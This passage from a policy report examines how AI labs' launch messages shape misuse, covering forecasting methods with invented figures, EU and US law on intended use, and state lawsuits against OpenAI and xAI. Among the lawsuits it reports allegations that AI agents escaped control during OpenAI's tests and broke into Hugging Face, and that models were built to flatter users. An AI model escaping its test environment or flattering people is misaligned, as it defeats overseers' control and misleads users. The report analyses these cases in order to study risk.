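Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, proposed a more systematic way to judge whether people will misuse a system. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the problem into three questions, which give the framework its name:

- Plausibility: can the system do the harmful thing at all?
- Performance: how well does it do it, compared with the alternatives?
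- Observed use: do people actually use it that way?

Testers of an image editor would first pose as abusive users and try to produce one harmful edit of a stranger's photograph. If they succeeded, researchers would measure how reliably and cheaply the editor makes such edits, and whether it is better than existing apps. People who already have another tool are unlikely to be drawn to one that offers no advantage. After release, the company would look at what people did with the editor, who they were and how often they did it.

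Real use can surprise even careful testers. Goldstein and Sastry recall that American officials in the 1980s feared the Soviet Union would break into US networks if the source code for encryption became public. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Observing use misses secretive people, who may differ from those who get caught, and the findings may not apply to the next model. To look further ahead, Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking panels of experts for forecasts, but they warn that such forecasts have a mixed record. They cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, in which most of the papers were right less than half the time.

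The framework does not include publicity as an input. If two companies released identical editors, one with a celebrity demonstration and the other with a line in its release notes, the answers to the first two questions would be the same for both. Publicity could fit into the framework, since Goldstein and Sastry say that the likelihood of misuse depends on people's skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model, and a message could change intentions. But they don't suggest measuring that effect.

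Publicity does influence the framework, although the framework doesn't account for it. Before researchers ask the three questions, they have to decide which misuses to investigate, and one suggested method is to look at what worries policymakers. If those worries come from the news, researchers will test whatever is getting attention. OpenAI's early focus on political deception shows how this can leave out other misuses.

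The labs' own practices come closer to treating a launch as a risk. OpenAI's 2022 list of precautions included risk analysis before release, a small initial group of users and reviews afterwards, but nothing about how it would announce a model. Tamkin, McCain and Handa (2024) described how Anthropic uses Clio, a tool that summarises conversations without exposing individual ones, to look for unexpected misuse during "critical periods like launches of new capabilities". This is a good use of monitoring, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new capability from the effect of the announcement, and it starts when people are already using the product.

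### A forecast for an invented image editor

A company could account for publicity when it forecasts misuse before a launch. Suppose it is about to give an image editor to 5 million accounts and wants to know how many of them will, in the first 14 days, ask for a sexualised edit of a real person without that person's consent. Its forecasters write down a fixed definition of such a request and count refused requests as well as granted ones, because the number granted also depends on the safeguards. The figures that follow are invented.

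The forecasters start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. In five earlier launches of comparable tools, 0.02%, 0.03%, 0.04%, 0.05% and 0.08% of accounts made such a request. The middle share, 0.04%, would be 2,000 of the 5 million accounts. The lowest and highest shares would give a range of 1,000 to 4,000, but five cases are few, so the forecasters widen it to 800 to 5,000. This is an 80% range, meaning it should contain the true number in about eight launches out of ten.

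Next, the forecasters adjust for the planned messages. The earlier launches also had announcements, so the base rate already includes the effects of a new tool and ordinary publicity. The adjustment should cover only what is unusual about this launch. The company plans a video in which a presenter changes the clothes of a person in a photograph. The forecasters guess the video will multiply the number of accounts by 1.5, with an 80% range from 0.75 to 3. The low end is below 1 because the video also states the rules, which may deter some people. The range is wide because no published experiment appears to have measured how such a message affects misuse.

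The central forecast is now 2,000 × 1.5, or 3,000 accounts. To get the new range, the forecasters shouldn't simply multiply the two low ends and the two high ends. That would assume that both guesses are badly wrong in the same direction, which is less likely than one of them being wrong. The base-rate range runs from the central figure divided by 2.5 to the central figure times 2.5, and the range for the video does the same with a factor of 2. If the two errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the factors combine like this:

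combined factor = exp √[(ln 2.5)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 3.2

The range is therefore 3,000 divided and multiplied by about 3.2, or 950 to 9,500 accounts.

The chief executive also wants to post a joke edit of a colleague. The forecasters guess that the post will multiply the number by another 1.5, but they are less sure of this estimate, so they give it a range of a factor of 2.5.

| Launch plan (invented figures) | Central forecast | 80% range |
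|---|---|---|
| Ordinary announcement | 2,000 | 800–5,000 |
| Video that alters a photograph of a person | 3,000 | 950–9,500 |
| The same video and the executive's joke | 4,500 | 1,000–20,000 |

The joke raises the central forecast by half but doubles the top of the range. A company that looked only at the central figures would miss most of the added risk.

The 14-fold rise in Grok's images is better treated as an extreme case in the forecast than as its multiplier. The rise is famous because it was so large, it measured images rather than people, and it came with a new editing button and perhaps a more compliant model. Using it as the multiplier would give 28,000 accounts. The forecasters put the chance of reaching at least that number at about 5% if the executive posts the joke, and at less than 1% with the video alone.

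### Daily indicators and a score

Once the editor is out, the company can check each day whether events are following the forecast. The most useful indicators would be:

- the number of accounts making their first abusive request, per 100,000 active accounts
- the share of abusive requests that the editor grants
- the share of those requests that closely resemble the video's example
- the difference in first requests between accounts that saw the executive's post and accounts that did not
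- complaints from people who appear in the edited pictures

The indicators are most useful together. If more accounts make abusive requests while the editor carries out the same share of them as before, interest is growing. If that share rises first, the safeguards are probably failing. Complaints arrive late, but they can reveal edits that the company's software missed.

Daily figures also need a baseline. Anthropic found that personal use rises from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If the company launched its editor on a Friday, abusive requests might rise on Saturday simply because people were at home. Harmless edits of photos of people would be a good baseline, since they should rise at the same times.

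The forecasters can also update their estimate early. Suppose that in the earlier launches, half the accounts that made an abusive request in the first 14 days had done so by the fourth day. If 6,000 accounts have done so by the fourth day this time, the company should expect about 12,000 by day 14, which is above the range for the video alone. It could then cancel the executive's post or strengthen the safeguards. It should record exactly when it acts, because a low final count might mean that the response worked, not that the forecast was too high.

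To score the forecast, the company can turn it into a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether more than 5,000 accounts will make an abusive request. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that the company releases only the video:

| Forecast (invented figures) | Chance of more than 5,000 | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
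|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Adjusted for the video | 28% | 0.52 | 0.08 |

One launch can't show which forecast is better, because whichever leaned towards the actual result will score well. Over many similar launches, the adjusted forecast would score better on average if more than 5,000 accounts made abusive requests in over 19% of launches. That would be evidence that the company should include publicity in its forecasts. The company should also check whether about 80% of results fell inside the 80% ranges. If only half did, the forecasters were too confident.

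Few companies launch enough image editors to collect such a record alone, so they would have to pool their results. A company with a bad launch would have good reason to withhold its figures, and the shared base rate would then be too low. If companies agreed to submit every forecast before launch and every result afterwards, missing results would be visible.

All of this assumes that the forecasters picked the right misuse to count, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 shows how easily they could pick the wrong one. A precise forecast of sexualised edits would be little help if most of the people misusing the editor were forging receipts. Someone should therefore also read a random sample of requests every day, looking for abuse the forecasters didn't list.

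## How the law treats promotion as evidence of intended use

In most lawsuits over AI labs' public messages, the plaintiff argues either that the company deceived people about how safe or capable its product was, or that it encouraged a harmful use. If a company tells customers that its image editor refuses to alter photographs of strangers, but the editor does it anyway, that is deception, even if the company hoped nobody would try. If the company instead invites customers to try the editor on their neighbours, it is accused of encouragement, though everything it says may be true.

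Neither a deception case nor an encouragement case normally requires proof that the company's message changed what people did. In a deception case, the court compares what the company said with the facts. In an encouragement case, it uses the message mainly as evidence of what the company wanted people to do. A verdict against the company therefore wouldn't by itself show that the message affected people's behavior.

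### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, marketing helps define what a product is for. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in materials including the instructions and "promotional or sales materials and statements". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

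Under the Act, whether a use counts as misuse depends on the purpose the provider intended, not on whether the use causes harm or breaks rules. Even a harmless use can be misuse if the provider didn't intend it. A use that the provider advertises becomes part of the intended purpose, even if it is harmful. For example, if customers use an image editor sold for product photographs to undress strangers, that is foreseeable misuse, but it would be part of the editor's intended purpose if the company had advertised it for that use.

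The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a company can't avoid this duty by calling a popular use misuse. Promotion matters more in deciding whether a system is high-risk. Much of the Act's list of high-risk systems describes them by their intended use, such as filtering job applications or evaluating what students have learned. An advertisement can therefore move a product into a stricter legal category without any change to the software.

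It is less clear how this applies to a general-purpose chatbot. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance said that a provider could argue it had not designed its system for a high-risk purpose and had only failed to prevent one, but that this argument would fail if the provider's own documentation referred to high-risk uses. The definition of intended purpose also covers sales material, so a customer story about a firm that sorts job applicants with a chatbot could also undermine the argument.

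Labs that make general-purpose models, the models that chatbots run on, have separate duties. The Act defines these models by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of how a company markets them. Labs that make the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risk, which the Act defines partly by "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". This duty applies even if a lab doesn't publicize a dangerous capability.

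The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends. This partly answers a criticism in White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the definition of foreseeable misuse relies on an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider, the business using the system or someone else determines it. But several companies may be involved in one product. If a recruitment business sells another company's general chatbot for filtering applicants, the Act can treat the recruitment business as the provider of a high-risk system.

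The AI Act's definitions have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Amendments in 2026 postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. They also changed the definition of a safety component, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows, but not the wording on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which the Commission published in May 2026. For now, a careless advertisement for a hiring tool would mainly indicate obligations that will apply later.

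### Inducement from Grokster to Cox

US copyright law has the most developed rules on encouragement. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies sued two distributors of free file-sharing software. The distributors had courted former users of Napster, a service famous for pirated music. They had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and they earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement".

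The Court treated the messages chiefly as evidence of the companies' purpose. It said that, on the record before it, whether the messages had reached users did not matter. A company is liable only if someone infringes, but the copyright owner doesn't have to show that a particular user saw an advertisement and then copied a song. This standard is much easier to meet than the one a researcher would have to meet to demonstrate steering.

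In March 2026 the Court made promotion even more important when it reversed a judgment against Cox Communications, an internet provider whose subscribers shared pirated music. Sony and other record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the rule that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* describes a tailored service as one with no real commercial use beyond piracy.

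Cox had done neither. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026), the Court found no evidence that Cox had promoted or marketed infringement. The company had warned subscribers, suspended their service and closed accounts. Lower courts had held some companies liable because they knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. In Cox's case, the Court said that "mere knowledge" of how people will use a service is not enough.

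SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reports that all nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, gave different reasons. She worried that limiting liability to these two routes would leave copyright owners with little recourse against large-scale infringement, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*. She would have kept a broader test based on aiding and abetting, though she agreed that Cox wasn't liable under it.

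Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicts profound implications for online businesses. For AI labs, the important change is that copyright owners could rarely use one of the two remaining routes to secondary liability, which is to show that a lab tailored its product to infringement. Chatbots and image generators have too many lawful uses. The other route is inducement, for which the lab's publicity is likely to be the best evidence. If two labs know from their records that users are copying films, and only one of them jokes about it in a launch post, that lab faces a much greater risk of liability.

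Inducement in this sense applies to copyright, not to misuse in general. A student who has an AI browser take a quiz doesn't infringe anyone's copyright, so *Grokster* doesn't apply to Perplexity's advertisements for Comet. In other areas, courts usually turn to aiding and abetting, which is hard to prove from marketing alone. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun makers designed and named some weapons to appeal to drug cartels. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the weapons also appealed to law-abiding buyers. A lab could make a similar argument about an advertisement that appeals to both abusers and ordinary users.

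### Companies' own sample outputs

Copyright owners suing the makers of image and video generators have based parts of their cases on the companies' own galleries and advertisements. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, alleging that its image generator copied their characters and that Midjourney promoted the service by displaying pictures of those characters on a public page where users look for ideas. Midjourney denied wrongdoing, argued that training on copyrighted work was fair use, and pointed out that its terms require users to respect intellectual property.

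In September 2025 the two studios and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. They alleged that MiniMax advertised Hailuo with their characters and called it a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". If it did, the characters are stronger evidence of intended use than the slogan. The slogan might appeal to an independent filmmaker doing entirely original work, but showing the studios' characters suggests that people can use Hailuo to make videos of them.

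Sample outputs can support two separate claims. If the company displays an infringing picture, it may be infringing directly, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove what it wanted users to do. The same picture can also be evidence of inducement, because it shows users what the company hopes they will make. *Cox* affects only the inducement claim. A gallery that fills automatically with users' pictures is weaker evidence of purpose than an advertisement the company chose, although leaving the pictures up after complaints would strengthen that evidence.

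In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. They cited its chief executive's public statement that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. In August 2024, a federal judge allowed their inducement claim to proceed, partly because of that statement. At that early stage, judges assume that the alleged facts are true, so the decision didn't establish that the executive was right about the technology or that anyone had infringed because of what he said.

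### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

A product is a medical device in US law if its maker intends it for uses such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people responsible for a product's labelling, which it infers from what they say and do. Evidence can include advertising, written or spoken statements by the company's representatives, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company sells it.

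The following invented messages describe the same chatbot, running the same model and giving the same answers:

| Message | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| "Ask about symptoms and treatments. General information only." | Probably not a device |
| "Understand your blood test before you see your doctor." | Uncertain, because explaining a result can shade into diagnosis |
| "Upload your scan and find out whether you have cancer." | Almost certainly a device |

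If the company used the third message, it would generally need the FDA's authorisation before selling the chatbot, and might have to show how often the chatbot misses tumours. If it used the first, it might not need authorisation, even if thousands of users uploaded scans. Its knowledge of those uploads could still count against it, but it would be in a better position than if it had asked for scans.

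In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps doctors make decisions. The exemption covers tools for health professionals who can check the reasons for a recommendation themselves, but excludes software that analyses medical images. A chatbot that a company advertises to patients for reading scans therefore fails both conditions.

A disclaimer helps only if the rest of a company's publicity is consistent with it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But in its paper on the capability overhang, OpenAI had praised a patient's use of ChatGPT to interpret his lab results. OpenAI could reply that explaining a result is not diagnosis, but a regulator could read the story as evidence of a medical purpose.

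A product's design may also contradict its disclaimer. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was a medical device, although Whoop had marketed it for wellness. The agency said that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. The FDA has since relaxed its policy on wellness products, so it might now respond differently to the same wording.

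Musk's invitation to submit X-rays and MRI scans to Grok is much closer to the third message than to the first, and he made it as head of the company that built the chatbot. The FDA appears to have taken no public action over it. If the agency did act, it wouldn't have to estimate how many people uploaded a scan because of the post, since the post itself is evidence of the product's intended use.

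### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, as Stan reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, broke the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and created a public nuisance. It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

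Florida's case is mainly about deception. The complaint describes advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, price products for a family tamale business and fix cars. It quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and alleges that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also cites the settings menu, where OpenAI described ChatGPT's memory as making it "more helpful as you chat" before later changing the wording.

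Florida also alleges something close to steering in its passages on health. It says that OpenAI's promotion led users to believe that ChatGPT could diagnose medical conditions, and cites a study in which laypeople did no better with AI than by diagnosing themselves. It then says the promotion has had "deadly consequences", giving the example of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a dangerous combination of drugs was safe. Florida doesn't say there that he had seen any of OpenAI's health promotion, so although his death may be evidence that the product was dangerous, it doesn't show that an advertisement led him to ask.

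Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, when its products were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice.

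The states interpret "claims of safety" broadly. Their evidence includes OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ it gave its app. A parent might rely on an age rating more than on any advertisement, though few users would think of it as marketing.

Some of the claims have little to do with OpenAI's publicity. The states object to how OpenAI collects children's data and allege that it designed flattering models to keep people using them. Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Nebraska relies on a law against deceptive trade practices, a law on designing online services for children, and its Consumer Protection Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). If the states win on the children's design law alone, the result will show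 very little about OpenAI's publicity.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reported OpenAI's figure that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity. The company wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". These answers mostly concern the current product, but a deception case depends on whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true when it made them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers. The states replied that it was far from clear the new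 version was any less dangerous.

Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). In a wider investigation by several states, New York has demanded documents about OpenAI's advertising practices (ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*). Internal plans and test results could show what OpenAI expected a campaign to do, which outsiders can't learn from the advertisements.

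California's suit of 16 November is different because no user did anything wrong. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during OpenAI's own tests in July. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public its testing was strictly controlled while it removed safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, over both deception and reckless testing. It doesn't allege that OpenAI encouraged anyone to misuse a model.

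The complaint cites OpenAI's warnings as well as its assurances. The state says the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that the attack was foreseeable. A lab that publicises a danger may therefore create evidence that it knew about the danger. This could discourage labs from giving warnings, although a lab that stays silent may still have internal documents showing that it knew.

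*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reported the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesman said in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab had identified.

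California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a hypothetical million misleading messages to consumers against each defendant, the total would be $5 billion.

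None of these state suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive. The closest rulings concern Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Stan reported that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. Those decisions let cases continue but don't settle whether a company misled anyone.

### Actions over Grok

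US authorities were slow to act on the sexualised images that Grok made around New Year 2026. On 19 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that the tool was still operating in the United States with limited government intervention. California had opened an investigation five days earlier. In announcing it, the state's attorney general said that xAI had used Grok's "spicy mode" as a marketing point, and linked the mode to the spread of nonconsensual sexualised images. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a letter demanding stronger action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

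California's remark about marketing fits the encouragement theory better than the deception theory. A label advertising spicy pictures isn't false if the tool makes them, and Musk's picture of himself in a bikini wasn't a claim about safety. A plaintiff would more likely argue that the label, the picture and his laughing replies to edits of famous people showed what xAI wanted users to do.

xAI would have a reasonable answer to some of this. Adult content is legal in many forms, the man in the picture had agreed to it, and on 3 January Musk warned that people who made illegal content would face consequences. Cox benefited from warnings to its subscribers too. But Cox had also suspended service and closed accounts, whereas Musk gave his warning a day after laughing at the edited pictures, and Grok kept producing similar images. A court that was looking for xAI's purpose could give the warning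 less weight for that reason.

Because inducement is a copyright doctrine, a woman whose photograph somebody altered would need another basis for her claim, such as negligent design or invasion of privacy. Musk's posts could then be evidence that xAI should have foreseen the abuse, even if they weren't the reason that a particular stranger made the picture.

| Case | Main theory | What the messages help to prove |
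|---|---|---|
| *Grokster* | Encouragement | The companies wanted users to infringe |
| *Cox* | Encouragement, which the Court rejected | Cox had discouraged infringement |
| Midjourney and MiniMax | Encouragement, alongside direct copying | The companies promoted copies of famous characters |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Mostly deception | OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's safety and reliability |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Mostly deception | OpenAI gave parents false assurances |
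| California v. OpenAI | Deception and reckless testing | OpenAI promised control and knew the danger |
| California's Grok investigation | Mostly encouragement | xAI used explicit content to sell Grok |

### Proving that a message caused harm

Attorneys general often have less to prove than private plaintiffs. Under many consumer protection laws, a state only has to show that a statement was likely to mislead people, not that a particular person believed it. A private plaintiff who sues over an injury usually has to prove that the company's conduct caused it. If the claim rests on a message, the plaintiff has to show that the victim, or whoever hurt the victim, saw the message and acted on it.

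Usage records could help, but they may not settle the matter. In the earlier invented example, Musk's post accounts for either 56% or about a third of the abusers who saw it, depending on the assumption. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a victim of one of those abusers would have a plausible statistical argument with the first figure but not with the second. Even with the first, a judge might want direct evidence about the person who made the picture, because 56% describes the group.

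### Free speech and executives' posts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far the government can punish promotion. It gives considerable protection to truthful advertising of lawful products, but none to false or misleading advertising. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that courts can still use speech as evidence of intent. It can be hard to tell whether the government is using speech as evidence or punishing it. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted an approved medicine for unapproved uses, because it believed the government had prosecuted him for the speech itself.

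Vague boasts are hard to challenge in court because judges often treat them as "puffery", exaggeration that no sensible customer would rely on. OpenAI could argue that the phrase "Ph.D. level experts" is puffery, and Florida could answer that people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms do take such claims seriously. A specific claim, such as an error rate or a promise that a monitor watches every test, is riskier to make because it is easier to check. Warnings and opinions about AI policy generally have more legal protection than advertisements because they contribute to public debate.

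An executive usually can't avoid these rules by posting from a personal account. The FDA's rules cover statements by a company's representatives, and American courts generally admit employees' statements about their jobs as evidence against the company. A company can also adopt a personal account as its own. In 2013 Tesla told investors that they might find information about the company on Elon Musk's Twitter account. The EU's definition of intended purpose covers statements by "the provider", which is usually a company, and doesn't specify when an executive's joke counts as the provider's statement.

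Musk would struggle to present his posts about Grok as private, since he runs xAI, owned the platform and was showing off the product. Their meaning is more open to dispute. His request for medical scans told people exactly what to do, while a picture of himself in a bikini could be an invitation to edit pictures of strangers, an advertisement for harmless jokes, or just a joke.

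## Reviewing launch messages as part of a product's safety

Courts usually examine a company's messages after someone has suffered harm. The company could examine them before it publishes them, just as it already tests its models. The argument that it should do so runs as follows:

- A lab's messages affect what users try.
- Some of the uses that they encourage do harm.
- The lab controls its messages and can foresee some of their effects.
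- A company should take reasonable steps to prevent harm that it can foresee.
- Therefore, the lab should review its messages as it reviews the model.

The conclusion treats messages as part of a product's safety surface, which is every part of a release that can raise or lower harm, including the model, its safeguards, the access rules and the interface.

### How well the premises hold up

Evidence that messages affect use is mixed. The experiments with startups and Danish workers gave very different results, and neither measured misuse. A lab doesn't need certainty to justify a cheap check, though. A review is worthwhile if:

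chance that the message adds misuse × extra cases × harm per case × share of harm prevented > cost of the review

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message could add 500 cases of fraud that cost victims $1,000 each, and that a review would prevent 30% of this harm. A $6,000 review would pay for itself if the message had more than a 4% chance of causing this fraud. If the message could add only 10 cases, the review would save at most $3,000, half its cost. Money is a poor measure of some harms, such as those from a fake intimate image, but the calculation shows why reviewers should concentrate on a few risky examples instead of checking every post equally.

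Some promoted uses, such as sexualised edits of strangers' photographs, are clearly harmful, but others, such as homework help, are harder to judge. Total harm can also stay the same if misuse only moves from one product to another. A message that encourages a harmful use often encourages good ones too, which is a reason to revise the message before considering withholding it.

A lab can decide what goes into its advertisements, buttons and launch posts. It has less control over what its executives say, and very little over the screenshots that users share.

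The premise about foresight is easier to dispute. xAI (2026) acknowledges in its safety framework that it is difficult to anticipate everything the public might do with its models, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports this. But reviewing a single demonstration is easier than trying to list every use of a model. A reviewer can start by asking what would happen if a user repeated the demonstration with one change. For Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, the change was to use a photograph of someone who hadn't agreed.

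People also disagree about whether developers are responsible for what users do. Solaiman (2023) reports in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that about half of researchers in natural language processing think professionals should be responsible. The case for responsibility is stronger for messages than for models, because a company chooses every example in its launch video, while a general-purpose model has many uses that its developer never chose.

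Reviewing launch messages is only partly like testing a model. Testers can give a model the same request a thousand times before release, but a company can't repeatedly publish an advertisement to see how people react. It can, however, test what the model does when users try what the advertisement suggests, so reviewing messages is partly a way to find better tests for the model.

### What the labs' frameworks cover

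Many AI developers publish a framework that explains how they assess severe risks and decide whether to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have done so. The current frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't describe any review of demonstrations, example prompts, advertisements or executives' posts.

OpenAI (2026) published its newest framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers risk levels, safeguards, monitoring after launch and responses to incidents. OpenAI considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, which could include publicity, but the document doesn't mention it. The framework also focuses on harms such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in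 damage, which are much larger than most of the misuse this report covers.

OpenAI's internal practice may be changing. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting that framework after its Astra model approached a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring as the company's main protections.

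Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a designated officer to review major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy a model, for consistency with the policy, but it doesn't require the same review for launch videos.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to covering publicity. When a model reaches one of Google's risk thresholds, the company can consider the likelihood of misuse, the scale of the release and how often people have attempted similar misuse. A launch campaign could affect how many people use the model and how many of them try to misuse it, so Google could add publicity to its review without redesigning the process.

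Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes how the company tests its models on thousands of scenarios before and after adding safeguards, and automatically monitors live traffic. It doesn't mention launch messages. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company released the model because its safeguards had reduced risk to "moderate or lower" in every area.

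xAI adopted its current framework in June 2026 to manage significant risks from developing, deploying and releasing its models. Musk's posts around New Year, several months earlier, gave little sign that anyone at the company was checking what he published about Grok.

The frameworks probably leave out launch messages partly because they focus on catastrophes. Labs may also review their advertising under unpublished rules, and their lawyers presumably look for false claims. But a lawyer checking whether an advertisement is true won't necessarily ask what users could do by imitating it.

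### Norms for publishing research

AI researchers have developed more guidance on publishing risky findings than on advertising risky products. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It followed OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and a decision by NeurIPS, a major AI conference, to ask authors about the broader impact of their work. The paper named communicators among the people involved in AI research but made no recommendations for them. It also largely excluded the process of turning research into products.

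Several of Partnership on AI's recommendations to researchers would also suit launch messages. One is to discuss what their own work adds to a risk instead of repeating general dangers. Likewise, someone reviewing an advertisement for a voice-cloning tool should ask what that advertisement makes easier, rather than discuss fraud in general. Another recommendation is to start early, while plans are still easy to change. Reviewers who first see a video the night before launch can do little except approve or block it.

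Another recommendation was to separate two questions, how well authors discuss the risks of their work and whether those risks are too great to publish it. If an honest list of dangers could get a paper rejected, its authors would have a reason to leave some out. Marketing staff would face the same temptation if every risk they reported counted against their campaign.

Partnership on AI also described options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as removing parts of a paper, releasing work in stages or giving code only to vetted people. Solaiman's later framework divides releases into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. But two companies could choose the same level of access and still announce their models very differently.

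### A review of an invented voice-cloning launch

Suppose a company is about to release a tool that copies a person's voice from a short recording and uses it to read any text aloud. The company forbids copying a voice without permission, and enforces this by requiring the speaker to read a sentence aloud before the tool will copy their voice.

Reviewers first list every planned example, including those in advertisements, buttons, customer stories and executives' posts. For each one, they look for the smallest change that would turn it into misuse. The change might be to the person, their consent, the audience or the purpose.

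| Planned example | What changes | Nearest harmful variant |
|---|---|---|
| An employee copies her boss's voice for an agreed joke | The boss hasn't agreed | Someone impersonates a manager to deceive staff |
| The chief executive posts an actor's copied voice, with permission | The actor hasn't agreed | Someone fakes an endorsement |
| A patient saves his voice before throat surgery | The recording is of someone else | Someone copies a voice from old recordings |
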